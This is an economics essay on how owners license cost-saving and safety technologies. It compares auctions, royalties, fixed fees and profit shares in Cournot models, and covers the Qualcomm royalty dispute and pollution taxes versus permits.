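In the simple Cournot market with identical firms, the owner of a cost-saving process never earns most by selling to nobody, because the first licensee always gains more than its rivals lose. Selling to nobody can be most profitable only if the technology harms others more than it benefits its buyer. Weapons fit that description much better than production processes do. Even Ukraine's missiles are a loose example, since some of the American money was for the cost of dismantling them.

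The scheme also depends on a credible threat. A buyer that doubts the owner would sell to that buyer's worst enemy has no reason to pay. The model covers only one item, so it cannot show how many licences an owner should sell.

Jehiel and colleagues also study buyers that know how much they would gain and how much harm they would do, when the owner knows neither. A buyer's willingness to pay depends on its own gain, so its bid gives the owner no separate information about the harm. The owner has to rely on the average harm expected from a buyer with that gain. It may therefore sell to an unusually dangerous buyer when it should have kept the item. It may also refuse a sale that would have done more good than harm, because holding out for a high price earns more on average.

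### Staying away from the auction

When a firm fears some rivals more than others, bidding at all can be a mistake. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) describes the fight between the French food company BSN and Italy's Agnelli family for control of the mineral-water company Perrier. BSN eventually proposed that Nestlé, a powerful competitor, should get Perrier, because BSN's head feared the Agnellis more.

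Suppose firms A, B and C would each gain 10 from an exclusive licence. These are their losses if a rival gets it:

| Firm | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins | Loss if C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | – | 3 |
| C | 8 | 1 | – |

Firms A and C are close rivals. C will bid up to 18 to keep the licence from A, so A has to pay about 18 to win and ends up 8 worse off than before the technology appeared. If A stays out of the auction, C is bidding only to keep the licence from B and will go no higher than 11. B will bid up to 13, so B wins. A then loses 4 instead of 8, and the technology's owner collects about 11 instead of 18.

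A likely loser can have the same reason to stay away, if its presence would make another bidder bid enough to win for fear of losing to it. In both cases the firm has to convince the others that it will not bid. The effect also requires at least three firms, and they must fear some rivals more than others. It therefore does not arise in the basic three-firm example, where every rival is equally dangerous.

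Owners can also exploit such differences when they choose whom to license. In 1947, shortly after the US government filed an antitrust suit over cellophane, the chemical company Du Pont licensed a fairly small firm, Olin Industries. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that Du Pont wanted to show the court that it had competitors, but apparently also wanted to keep the much stronger Dow Chemical out of the market.

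### A royalty for the losers

An auction leaves some firms without the technology even though it would cost the owner nothing to let them use it. Giebe and Wolfstetter (2006), in *License Auctions with Royalty Contracts for Losers*, propose a remedy in which the owner auctions a limited number of licences, then offers every loser the right to use the technology for a per-use royalty equal to the whole saving from each use.

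In the three-firm example, the owner auctions two licences for 24 each and offers the third firm a royalty of 4 per unit. That firm's unit cost is 12 whether it accepts or not, so it still makes 1 unit and earns 1. Losing the auction is no more attractive than before, so the bids stay at 24. The owner collects 48 + 4 = 52, more than from any earlier arrangement, including the 46.7 from a two-part tariff. All three firms now use the process, and the total benefit rises from 44 to 48. The price stays at 13, so customers gain nothing from the third firm's adoption.

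A royalty equal to the entire saving gives the losing bidder no reason to adopt. In the model, a firm accepts the licence when it is indifferent, but a real firm would also have to learn the new process and let someone inspect its sales. The owner would probably have to set the royalty somewhat lower, which would let the loser keep part of the saving and so reduce the bids a little.

In their 2007 paper, Giebe and Wolfstetter let the owner charge the winners a royalty as well. This solves the problem that the ideal number of licensees is rarely a whole number. An owner that would like to license one and a half firms can license two and use a small royalty to reduce their output. Every firm adopts the technology and none has to leave the market.

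Customers may still prefer the ordinary auction. If its winners would drive the other firms out of the market, the price falls below the old unit cost, while under the combined scheme the price always stays above that cost. With twenty firms and a saving of 5 per unit, customers would pay 11.25 after an ordinary auction and about 12.17 under the combined scheme.

There is little direct evidence that owners use the full scheme. The closest parallel Giebe and Wolfstetter offer is software for personal computers, where manufacturers could sometimes choose between a single payment for unlimited copies and a royalty on each copy. But those manufacturers could choose freely, while the scheme works only if the owner limits the number of single-payment licences. Giebe and Wolfstetter suggest that the scheme might also suit firms with different attitudes to risk, since cautious firms could lose the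 auction and pay only for what they used.

### Why royalties win in large industries

The advantage of an auction over a fixed fee depends on each firm being large enough to matter. With twenty firms, one refusal hardly changes the competition that the refusing firm faces, so auctioning three licences earns almost exactly what a fixed fee does. A royalty, by contrast, earns more as the number of firms grows. The table shows the owner's income when the process cuts the unit cost from 12 to 7:

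| Number of firms | Ordinary auction | Royalty of 5 | Auction with royalties for winners and losers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| 20 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| 100 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 60.1 |

Once there are ten firms, the royalty earns the owner more than the ordinary auction. Sen and Tauman explain this by finding a ceiling on what the owner can earn from either method. Here the ceiling is 60, the saving of 5 multiplied by the 12 units that customers would buy at a price equal to the old unit cost. Under the royalty, every firm has an effective unit cost of 12, and as more firms compete, the price falls towards 12 and sales rise towards 12 units. The owner collects 5 on each unit, so its revenue approaches 60. An auction in a large industry falls short of the ceiling because, as with a fixed fee, the owner can license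 only a whole number of firms. The three licensees earn 54.2 between them, however many unlicensed firms there are.

*Patents and Licenses* states the result for both auctions and fixed fees, under a general class of demand functions. Bagchi and Mukherjee (2011), in *Technology licensing in a differentiated oligopoly*, found something similar for firms whose products differ. If the differences between the products fall within a certain range and there are enough potential licensees, a royalty is better than an auction for both the owner and society.

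When the products are identical, whichever method is better for society depends on whether the firms without a licence stay in business. With twenty firms and a saving of 5, all the firms without a licence close after the auction, and the total benefit is 63.6, compared with 57.1 under the royalty. With a saving of 5.5, eighteen firms survive without a licence and make about 0.86 units with the old process, at an extra cost of 5.5 per unit. The total benefit is then 61.2 under the auction and 62.9 under the royalty, although customers still pay less after the auction.

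## What if the owner competes with the firms it licenses?

An owner that competes with its licensees, such as an AI developer that offers a method to another developer, gains from licensing only if the licence income exceeds the profit it loses by strengthening a rival. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, call these the revenue effect and the rent dissipation effect.

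The balance depends on how the owner charges. The outside owner in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* does better with a fixed fee, but a competing owner often does better with a royalty.

### Two firms and one invention

Suppose two firms sell in a market where the price equals 24 minus total output, and each has a unit cost of 12. Each makes 4 units and earns 16. One of them then invents a process that saves 3 per unit. If it keeps the process to itself, it makes 6 units and earns 36, while its rival makes 3 units and earns 9.

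If the owner licenses the process for a fixed fee, both firms have a unit cost of 9 and each earns 25 before the fee. The rival will pay up to 16, because it would earn 9 without a licence. At that fee, the owner earns 25 + 16 = 41, and the 16 more than makes up for the 11 it loses to stronger competition.

With a royalty of 3, the rival's effective unit cost is still 12. Both firms produce as much as they would without a licence, so the owner still earns 36 from its own sales. It also collects 3 on each of the rival's 3 units, which brings its total to 45.

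The table compares this process with one that saves 9 per unit:

| Saving per unit | Terms | Price | Rival's net profit | Owner's total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | No licence | 15 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | Fixed fee of 16 | 14 | 9 | 41 |
| 3 | Royalty of 3 | 15 | 9 | 45 |
| 9 | No licence | 13 | 1 | 100 |
| 9 | Fixed fee of 48 | 10 | 1 | 97 |
| 9 | Royalty of 9 | 13 | 1 | 109 |

In this market, the owner of the better process would refuse to license it to its rival for a fixed fee if the process saves more than 8. The rival won't accept less than it would earn without a licence, so the owner can gain only what the licence adds to the two firms' combined profit. When the process saves 3, a licence raises that profit from 45 to 50. When it saves 9, the owner nearly has the market to itself without licensing, and adding a second low-cost firm would reduce the combined profit from 101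 to 98.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, reached the same conclusion in a model where two firms compete to develop an invention, decide whether to license it for a fixed fee, and then sell their products. In the model, firms do not license major innovations, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. This hurts customers because the withheld inventions are the ones that would reduce prices the most. In the example, a licence for the better process would have cut the price from 13 to 10.

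The example also assumes that the owner can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and collect the whole gain. Katz and Shapiro found that if the licensee keeps most of the gain, the possibility of licensing can even reduce the reward for inventing.

### How a royalty keeps the rival's costs high

Wang (1998) showed in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* that an owner that competes with its licensee can earn more from a royalty than from a fixed fee when the innovation is not drastic. Under a fixed fee the two firms compete on equal terms, but under a royalty the owner keeps its cost advantage.

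A royalty therefore spreads the technology without increasing competition. In the example, both firms use the new process, but the rival still behaves like a firm with a unit cost of 12, and customers pay the same price as they would without a licence. The licence's only benefit is a saving of 3 on each of the rival's 3 units, and the owner collects all 9. A fixed fee would have produced a total benefit of 14.5, including 9.5 for customers.

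For the better process, the owner will either charge a royalty or not license the process. A royalty gets the rival to use it, which adds 9 to the total benefit. A fixed fee would add 34.5, but the owner would not accept one. A royalty does not help with a drastic innovation, which in this market would be a saving of 12, because the rival would have no sales on which to pay a royalty and the owner would keep the process to itself.

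As with the royalty for losing bidders, the owner would have to charge a little less than the whole saving to give the rival a reason to adopt. A royalty of 2.5 instead of 3 would leave the rival with 11.1 and the owner with 42.4, still slightly more than the owner would earn from a fixed fee.

### Taking a share of the rival's profit

An owner can also ask for a percentage of the licensee's profit. Colombo, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Equivalence between fixed fee and ad valorem profit royalty* that an outside owner selling a given number of licences can earn the same from a profit share as from a fixed fee. A profit share does not change how much the licensee wants to produce, because the output that maximises its whole profit also maximises any fraction of it. In the earlier example with three firms, each licensee earned 16 and paid a fee of 15, which left it with 1. A profit share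 of 15/16 (about 94%) would leave it with the same amount.

However, a percentage fee and a fixed fee can differ if the owner offers the same terms to every firm. Under the percentage fee, a firm that signed alone would earn 36 but keep only 2.25, compared with 9 if it did not sign. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which nobody signs because nobody else does. To rule it out, the owner would have to lower the percentage to slightly less than 75%, which would bring in about 36 instead of 45. With a fixed fee just under 15, every firm would sign whatever the others did.

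For a competing owner, a profit share differs from a fixed fee even with only one licensee. The owner receives part of its rival's profit, which depends on the market price, so it has a reason to cut its own output and keep the price high. A per-unit royalty gives it no such reason in the Cournot model, because the royalty depends only on the licensee's output, which the owner takes as given.

In the two-firm example with a saving of 3, the rival would agree to give the owner about 81% of its profit. The owner would then make only about 1.3 units and the rival 6.8. The price would rise to about 15.84, and the owner would earn 46.8, more than under the royalty. Colombo and colleagues prove that, with linear demand and a non-drastic innovation, the owner always prefers a profit share to a royalty and a royalty to a fixed fee. Customers prefer the reverse, because prices are highest under a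 profit share and lowest under a fixed fee.

Customers can even be worse off than before the invention. If the process saved only 1 per unit, the profit share would raise the price to about 16.2, from 16 when neither firm had the process. Colombo and colleagues suggest that regulators might cap profit shares, since taking a share of a competitor's profit works much like owning part of the competitor.

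### When a competing owner prefers a fixed fee

An owner that cannot produce much gains little from a cost advantage. *Licensing with capacity constraint* (Colombo, Filippini and Sen, 2020) shows that a competing owner with little capacity prefers a fixed fee, as an outside owner does with only one possible licensee. In the two-firm market, the competing owner prefers a fixed fee when it can make fewer than 1.5 units if the process saves 3, or fewer than 4.5 if it saves 9.

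Suppose the process saves 9 and the owner can make at most 4 units. It would earn 52 without licensing, 88 with a royalty of 9, and 90.25 with a fixed fee. A larger owner would refuse to license the same invention for a fixed fee, but the smaller owner gains by licensing it that way. A two-part tariff, with a royalty of 4 and a fee of 26.25, would raise its earnings to 94.25. An owner with too little capacity to serve the market alone would even license a drastic innovation. This could matter for small firms, which often invent things they lack the factories or sales staff to exploit.

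A fixed fee can also earn the owner more when the two firms sell different products. Suppose each firm's price falls by 1 for every unit it sells but by only 0.5 for every unit its rival sells. With a saving of 9, the owner would earn 92.2 without licensing, 124.6 with a royalty and 128.2 with a fixed fee. A stronger rival takes less of the owner's business than it would if the products were identical, so the owner gains more by letting it expand and charging for the extra profit. With a saving of 3, the royalty would earn slightly more.

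More licensing between competing firms is not always good for society. Erkal (2004), in *Optimal Licensing Policy in Differentiated Industries*, concludes that the best licensing policy would result in no technology transfer if the innovation was small and the products were close substitutes. A small cost saving may not outweigh the loss of competition that licensing can cause.

An owner is more willing to license when there is a third firm, because some of the licensee's gain then comes from that firm. If three firms compete and one invents the process that saves 9, licensing it to one rival would force the third firm to close and raise the combined profit of the owner and licensee from 95.6 to 98. With only two firms, licensing lowered their combined profit. The owner would earn about 97.4 by licensing for a fixed fee, compared with 95.1 if it kept the process to itself.

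*Choosing a Licensee from Heterogeneous Rivals* (Creane, Ko and Konishi, 2012) proves a more general result for markets in which at least one other firm stays in business. If demand is linear or bends in a particular way, giving a rival the owner's full cost advantage always raises the two firms' combined profit. The most profitable partner is usually neither the strongest rival nor the weakest, because a strong rival has little to gain from the technology and a very weak one would expand enough to push the price down sharply.

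### Several owners with competing technologies

In the cases so far, only one firm has had a technology to license. Arora and Fosfuri consider several producers that have each patented their own way of making a product and can license it to newcomers that could not otherwise enter the market. A producer with no competitors would not license, because the newcomer's fee would be smaller than the monopoly profit the producer lost. With two or more producers, the others bear part of the loss from the newcomer's entry, so licensing can be profitable.

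Suppose two such producers have a unit cost of 12 in the same market as before, and each can license one newcomer and collect the newcomer's entire profit as a fee. The table shows what one owner earns, depending on what both do:

| | Other owner does not license | Other owner licenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This owner does not license | 16 | 9 |
| This owner licenses | 18 | 11.5 |

Each owner earns more by licensing, whatever the other does. An owner that doesn't license may still lose business to the other owner's licensee, and it receives no fee. So both license and earn 11.5 each, though each would have earned 16 if neither had. Customers benefit because the price falls from 16 to 14.4.

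The cost of arranging a licence can change this outcome. If writing the contract and teaching the newcomer cost 2.2, neither owner would license first, because doing so would reduce its earnings from 16 to 15.8. But if one owner did license, the other would follow, because that would raise its earnings from 9 to 9.3. Two industries with the same technology and costs could therefore end up with very different amounts of licensing. Arora and Fosfuri found this possibility in their full model, where owners can sell more than one licence.

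They also found that stronger patents can hurt the firms that hold them. Strong patents make licences cheaper to arrange, which encourages owners to compete in selling technology as well as products. Owners would then have a reason to agree among themselves to stop licensing. Independent research laboratories make this harder because they have no product sales to protect, and their licensing can lead producers to license more too. There can be more licensing than is best for society if each licence is expensive to arrange and many owners are already competing.

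In this model, owners license less when their products differ, because the newcomer makes the same variety as the owner that licensed it and so mostly takes that owner's customers. In the earlier example, by contrast, product differences made a fixed fee attractive because the licensee kept its own distinct product.

The chemical industry offers some support. Arora and Fosfuri report extensive licensing in petrochemicals, pulp and paper, and air separation, where producers sell much the same thing, and little in pharmaceuticals and organic chemicals, where products differ. But these industries also differ in how firms do research and how quickly competitors can enter, which could also explain the pattern. The companies were not sure that licensing was wise. Critics of Union Carbide said that its liberal licensing of a process for making plastics had reduced profits for the whole industry,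 including its own.

### Equal royalties and unequal burdens

In a dispute over Qualcomm, American courts considered whether a competing owner treats its rivals fairly when it charges everyone the same royalty. Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and holds patents that every phone on those networks needs. It refused to sell its chips to phone makers that did not take a patent licence, and the licence required a royalty on every phone, including those with a rival's chip.

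The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Qualcomm of using its power over chips to add a surcharge to the reasonable royalty for its patents. A trial court agreed in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision in August 2020. The appeals court accepted that a charge on all phones could not influence a phone maker's choice of chip.

*Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* tests that reasoning in a model with two chip makers, Qualcomm and Intel. It compares the surcharge with a government tax of the same amount on every phone. The two are identical to Intel, because both add to the price a phone maker pays to use Intel's chip. But Qualcomm keeps the surcharge, whereas it would have to pay the tax to the government.

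Qualcomm has less reason to raise the price of its chip under the surcharge than under the tax. If a higher price loses it a sale, it avoids paying the tax on that phone. Under the surcharge, it gains from a lost sale only if the phone maker uses an Intel chip instead, because it then collects a royalty on Intel's sale. Some lost sales don't go to Intel, as when people keep their old phones for longer.

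Suppose half of the sales that either firm loses go to the other. Using the paper's formulas for linear demand, these are the effects of a $10 charge on every phone, where the full price of a chip includes the royalty and any tax:

| | Tax | Surcharge paid to Qualcomm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the full price of Qualcomm's chip | $6.67 | $4 |
| Rise in the full price of Intel's chip | $6.67 | $6 |
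| Change in Intel's margin per chip | −$3.33 | −$4 |
| Change in Qualcomm's margin per chip | −$3.33 | +$4 |

Under the surcharge, Intel also loses four times as many sales as Qualcomm does. The two firms' prices would rise equally only if every sale one firm lost went to the other. Even then, Qualcomm would gain at the expense of phone makers and their customers.

The paper's author, Sang-Seung Yi, has been an expert witness against Qualcomm in other cases. Others had already made similar criticisms. In *Federal Trade Commission vs. Qualcomm*, Shapiro and Waehrer argued that the policy raised rival chip makers' costs and strengthened Qualcomm's power over the chip market. Shapiro had been the FTC's economic expert in the case. In *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion*, Cotter (2020) also faulted the court for failing to understand how Qualcomm's patent licensing affected competition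 in chips.

The court's opinion, which WIPO reproduces, makes a broader case for Qualcomm. Qualcomm charged royalties only to phone makers, so rival chip makers could use its patents for free. A phone needed those patents whichever chip it contained, so phone makers were not paying for something they did not use. If the royalty was too high, the harm fell on Qualcomm's customers and was a matter for patent law. The court also noted that Intel and MediaTek had entered the market successfully, and that Apple had decided in 2014 to make Intel its main supplier.

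Truth on the Market's *A Bargaining Model v. Reality in FTC v. Qualcomm* (2019) likewise argued that the FTC's economic model conflicted with the market evidence, and that a court should reject a model that does. It criticized Shapiro's model of how the companies bargained, not the later model of chip prices.

The 2026 analysis is convincing on the narrow point that an equal charge can have unequal effects. Intel's entry does not refute it, because the model predicts that a rival will sell and earn less, not that it will always leave the market. But the model does not measure how large the surcharge was or how many sales Intel lost, and it cannot establish whether the policy was illegal. Raising a reasonable per-phone royalty would also shift the two prices in the same way as raising an excessive one, because the model's prices depend only on the total that Qualcomm collects.

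## Does the theory hold for a technology that protects everyone?

Licensing theory usually assumes that a firm without a licence loses when a rival gets one, and that the technology's owner profits from the fear of that loss. With a safety method, firms without a licence can instead benefit when a rival adopts it, because they gain a cost advantage over that rival. They may also benefit from the rival's improved safety, since a serious accident at one firm can frighten customers and bring lawsuits and stricter rules across the whole industry.

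### Two firms and a free safety method

In this illustrative example with invented numbers, the two firms from the previous section each have a unit cost of 12 and sell in a market where the price equals 24 minus total output. Anyone may use a safety method without paying a licence fee, but it adds 3 to the cost of each unit, and customers will not pay more for the safer product. Each firm that adopts the method reduces its own and its rival's expected losses from an accident by *b* each.

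The table shows each firm's profit plus whatever it saves in expected losses:

| Who adopts | Price | Adopter | Non-adopter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm | 16 | – | 16 |
| One firm | 17 | 4 + *b* | 25 + *b* |
| Both firms | 18 | 9 + 2*b* | – |

Both firms are better off if they both adopt than if neither does when *b* is above 3.5 (9 + 2*b* > 16). But a firm will adopt alone only if *b* is above 12 (4 + *b* > 16), and it will join a rival that has already adopted only if *b* is above 16 (9 + 2*b* > 25 + *b*).

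When *b* is 10, each firm would get 29 if both adopted and 16 if neither did. Yet neither adopts, because a firm whose rival adopted could get 35 by holding back. When *b* is 14, one firm adopts and gets 18, while the other gets 39. Each would rather be the one that doesn't adopt, so both may wait for the other to act. Both adopt only when *b* is above 16.

A rival's adoption protects a firm whether or not the firm adopts too, so this protection does not affect the firm's decision. A firm's willingness to pay for the method is therefore *b* − 12 if its rival has not adopted and *b* − 16 if it has. Each adoption is worth 2*b* to the two firms together, and perhaps much more to the public, but the adopter counts only its own *b*.

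Customers also pay for part of the safety. When both firms adopt, the price rises from 16 to 18 and customers lose 14. If the method protected only the two firms, joint adoption would be worth its combined cost to firms and customers only if *b* exceeded 7. Any protection for the public would lower that threshold.

Adding a third identical firm makes free riding worse. If each adoption still saves every firm *b*, all three gain from adopting together if *b* exceeds about 1.3, but the last firm will join the other two only if *b* exceeds about 15.2.

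The result also depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a single unsafe product is enough to cause the accident, so the technology helps only if both firms adopt it, saving each 2*b*. Neither firm would then adopt alone, but once *b* exceeded 8, half the earlier figure, each would adopt if it were confident that the other would.

### The same method with a royalty or a fixed fee

Suppose the method costs nothing to run, but an outside owner charges for it. The owner could ask for a royalty of 3 per unit or a fixed fee of 9. When both firms adopt, each makes 3 units under the royalty, so each pays 9 either way.

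To the firms, the royalty is no different from a running cost of 3, and it leads to the same decisions as before. The fixed fee leaves their unit costs at 12, so each goes on earning 16 before paying it. A firm that adopts pays 9 and gains *b*, whatever its rival does. These are the values that *b* has to exceed:

| Charge | For both to gain from joint adoption | For a firm to adopt alone | For a firm to join its rival |
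| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Royalty of 3 | 3.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Fixed fee of 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |

Firms adopt more readily under the fixed fee, even though it costs them more. If both adopt, the fixed fee reduces each firm's profit by 9, while the royalty reduces it by 7 because customers bear part of the royalty through a higher price. But under the royalty, a firm whose rival adopts loses 16 by adopting too. It pays 9 to the owner and loses another 7 because it no longer has a cost advantage.

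A royalty usually spreads a cost-saving invention to more firms than a fixed fee does, but here the fixed fee leads more firms to adopt. If *b* is 10, both firms adopt at a fixed fee of 9, but neither adopts at a royalty of 3.

The owner would also prefer the fixed fee. With *b* at 10, it could collect almost 10 from each firm. To get both firms to adopt under a royalty, it would have to lower the rate to just under 1.9 per unit, which would bring in about 6.3 from each.

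But a fixed fee cannot make up for a running cost. If the method still cost 3 per unit to run, *b* would have to exceed 21 for a firm to adopt alone and pay the fee of 9, and exceed 25 for it to join its rival.

### An auction that everyone hopes to lose

Firms in an ordinary licence auction bid partly because they fear a rival will win, but when the licence is for a safety method, a firm may hope that its rival wins.

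Suppose the method costs nothing to run, *b* is 12, and the owner auctions a single licence with a minimum bid of 9. Both firms get the protection whichever one wins, so winning is worth no more than losing to the other firm. Each firm would rather pay 9 than see the licence go unsold, but it would prefer that the other firm buy it.

If the firms must decide at the same time, and the owner chooses at random when both bid the minimum, then in one equilibrium each firm bids with a probability of 40%. The licence then goes unsold 36% of the time, and the owner collects about 5.8 on average. If the owner instead offered the method to both firms at a fixed fee of 9, it would sell two licences and collect 18.

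A running cost of 3 makes winning worse than losing if the winner uses the method. The winner then gets 4 + *b* and the loser gets 25 + *b*, so the loser is ahead by 21 however much safety the method provides.

*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) describes the same problem among firms that want to keep out a newcomer. Suppose the newcomer would pay 5 for a licence to enter a market, and its entry would cost each of two existing firms 8. Either existing firm would pay 5 to keep the newcomer out, but would prefer that the other pay. If both take part in the auction, the one that pays would have done better to stay away and let the other buy the licence, so at least one of them will sometimes stay away.

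### What the example leaves out

Customers may be willing to pay for safety. If they would pay 2 more per unit for the safer product, the method's net cost would fall from 3 to 1. A firm would then adopt alone if *b* exceeded about 4.9, and join its rival in adopting if *b* exceeded about 5.3. If customers would pay more than 3, the method would give its user an advantage, and the ordinary theory of licensing would apply again. But customers have to be able to tell which product is safer, and they have less reason to pay for protection that goes to strangers.

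Liability makes it more expensive for a firm to refuse the method. Suppose courts make each firm pay for the harm its own product causes, and this costs 3 per unit without the method and nothing with it. A firm's unit cost is then 15 whether it adopts or not, so even a small *b* is enough to make it adopt. If the liability were 5 per unit, the owner could charge a royalty of up to 2, which is the liability saved minus the running cost.

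Firms also differ in size, and a large one may have more to lose from an accident. If each adoption saved the large firm 18 and the small one 2, and their production costs were the same, the large firm would always adopt and the small one never would. The large firm's products would then use the method, but they may not be the most dangerous ones.

### When pollution has a price

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where one firm pays for cleaner air that everybody breathes. In most of this literature, the government charges firms for pollution, either by taxing each ton or by requiring permits. It limits the number of permits, and firms can trade them.

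Scotchmer (2010), in *Cap-and-Trade, Emissions Taxes, and Innovation*, shows how an emissions tax creates a market for licences. A producer will pay a royalty no higher than the tax it saves, which for each unit is the tax rate multiplied by the reduction in emissions. If a power company emits one ton per unit of energy and pays a tax of $40 per ton, it will pay up to $16 per unit for a technology that cuts emissions by 40%. Without the tax, it would pay nothing for a technology that only reduces emissions.

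Permits can reward the technology's owner less than a tax does. As cleaner technology spreads, producers need fewer permits for each unit of energy, so the permit price falls and a licence saves them less. The tax rate stays the same unless the government changes it.

Suppose the price of energy is 100 minus total output, production itself costs nothing, and the old technology emits one ton per unit. A tax of 40 and a limit of 60 tons would both lead to an output of 60 at a price of 40. The table shows what happens when an owner licenses a technology that emits 40% less, if the government leaves its policy unchanged:

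| Policy | Royalty per unit | Units made with the new technology | Total output | Emissions | Owner's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax of 40 per ton | 16 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 960 |
| Limit of 60 tons | 8 | 50 | 80 | 60 | 400 |

Under the tax, every producer switches to the new technology and emissions fall. Under the limit, the owner leaves part of the industry with the old technology, because licensing more output would lower the prices of energy and permits too far. The owner would earn the same 400 from a technology that cut emissions by only 25%, so it has no reason to develop anything better. Scotchmer proves both points more generally.

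### Sharing the savings without a licence

Fischer, Parry and Pizer (1998), in *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous*, show why the owner cannot charge for the fall in permit prices. In their model, one of many polluting firms develops a cheaper way to clean up and offers it to the others for a fixed fee. Each can pay the fee or use a less effective imitation. The owner can charge no more than the last firm to adopt would lose by using the imitation instead.

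Suppose there is no imitation and each firm would emit 30 tons if it did nothing. Removing *a* tons costs *a*²/2 with the old technology and *a*²/4 with the new one. At a tax of 10 per ton, a firm with the old technology removes 10 tons and spends 250 in total on cleaning up and tax. With the new technology it removes 20 tons and spends 200, so a licence is worth 50.

Suppose the tax is replaced with an auction of permits that allows an average of 20 tons per firm. At first the permit price is also 10, and each firm again spends 250. Once every firm has the new technology, the permit price falls to 5 and each firm spends 125. But a single firm that kept the old technology would also benefit from the lower price, and would spend only 137.5. A licence is therefore worth only 12.5 to each firm, even though the technology has saved each firm 125.

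A firm without a licence still gets most of the benefit, much like a firm whose rival adopts a safety method. Fischer and colleagues say that such firms "free ride on the fall in permit price". They add that if there are only a few firms, the owner might collect some of the shared gain by threatening to withhold the technology from all of them. In a large industry, one firm going without the technology would not affect the permit price, so the owner cannot make this threat to firms one at a time.

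The result does not always favour a tax. If competitors can imitate the technology perfectly, the owner earns no fees under either policy. But an owner that pollutes still pays less for its own permits, so auctioned permits give it more reason to innovate than a tax does. Fischer and colleagues conclude that no policy is best in every case, and that the choice matters little unless an innovation cuts the cost of cleaning up by around 10% or more.

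Kolstad (2010), in *Regulatory Choice with Pollution and Innovation*, finds that an outside owner keeps the whole gain from a technology under permits but has to share it under a tax. This result depends on what the technology does. In Kolstad's model, it lowers the cost of removing each ton of pollution by a fixed amount, and the owner charges a fee for each ton removed. Permits limit pollution, so firms have to remove the same number of tons whatever the fee, and the owner can charge the entire saving. Under a tax, firms would clean up less if the fee were higher, so the owner has to leave them part of the saving.

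The owner's income also depends on what the government does after the invention. Denicolo (1999), in *Pollution-Reducing Innovations under Taxes or Permits*, finds that taxes and permits are fully equivalent if the government can adjust them once the technology exists. If it commits in advance, taxes give a stronger incentive than permits to invest in research when output after the innovation is high enough. Laffont and Tirole (1996) point out that permits compete with licences, since a producer can buy either the right to pollute or the means to avoid polluting. A government that wants to spread a new technology can issue more permits and so force the owner to lower its fee. Perino (2006), in *The Merits of New Pollutants and How to Get Them*, writes that this can leave the owner with nothing in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the new technology is perfectly clean.

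In all of these models, the government can measure what it charges for. That is fairly easy for tons of pollution, but not for the chance that a product will cause a rare accident. The general lesson still applies to safety methods. An owner can charge as much for a licence as the buyer saves by having it, so somebody first has to make the dangerous alternative expensive.

### Would free access be better?

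Even if fees discourage adoption, giving the technology away can also slow it when later users learn from the first one, according to Glachant and Ménière (2009) in *Technology Diffusion with Learning Spillovers*. In their model, adopting a technology has a one-off cost that starts to fall once one firm has adopted it. Every firm would rather follow than lead, so they may all wait even if leading would be profitable.

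The wait for a first adopter can be long. Suppose five firms could each gain 10 by adopting first or 15 by following, and future profits lose value at 5% a year. Glachant and Ménière's formula then gives an expected delay of eight years before anyone adopts.

Blended cement, which takes less energy to make than ordinary cement, is an example of the problem. An attempt to sell it in Indonesia in the early 1980s failed because of poor quality. When the producer Indocement tried again in 2004, it had to develop a version that used local materials and find out whether customers would accept it. By 2007 blended cement made up about 88% of its domestic sales, and other firms had begun to follow without having to do most of the research or take most of the risk.

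A patent holder can get adoption started by paying the first firm and charging the rest. Suppose the first firm to adopt would lose 10 and each of four followers would gain 15. With free access, no firm adopts. A patent holder could pay the first firm 10, collect 15 from each follower and keep 50. In the model, a patent holder with full control always brings about adoption at the best time for itself and the firms combined, but the firms keep none of the gain.

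A government subsidy can work less well. With only one follower, the leader's adoption is worth 15 to the follower, so the textbook remedy is to pay the leader 15. The leader then gets 5 in total, which is less than the follower's 15, so both firms keep waiting, for an expected 20 years at the same interest rate.

The patent holder's advantage disappears if followers can easily copy the technology. The patent holder then has no later income to pay the leader, and instead charges the leader because it is the only firm that cannot copy. Glachant and Ménière show that free access is better than a patent when imitation is cheap enough.

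The theory's case for patents is weaker for a technology that protects everyone. A firm benefits from the leader's experience with blended cement only if it adopts the technology too, so the patent holder can charge for that benefit by selling the firm a licence. But a firm benefits from a rival's safety method even if it never adopts the method itself. The patent holder could still pay the first adopter, but it could not withhold the benefit from the others. The model also assumes that one firm's adoption does not affect another's profits, so it leaves out the problem of losing business to cheaper rivals.

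The learning part of the argument may still apply to safety methods. If the first user learns how to run a method cheaply, the owner has a reason to help that user, and a free licence alone may not be enough.

### What makes firms invest in safer products

Evidence from medical devices shows that customers' fears can create a market for safety. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after October 2009, when news broke that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in CT scans. The press reported this and similar accidents widely. The share of patients who believed that CT scans could raise the risk of cancer was 3% in a 2002 survey and 25% in a 2010 survey.

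Galasso and Luo compared patents on ways to control or reduce radiation with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. Liability rules had not changed, but after 2010 the safety patents rose to about 110% above the level predicted from the other patents, and applications to market new radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to other devices.

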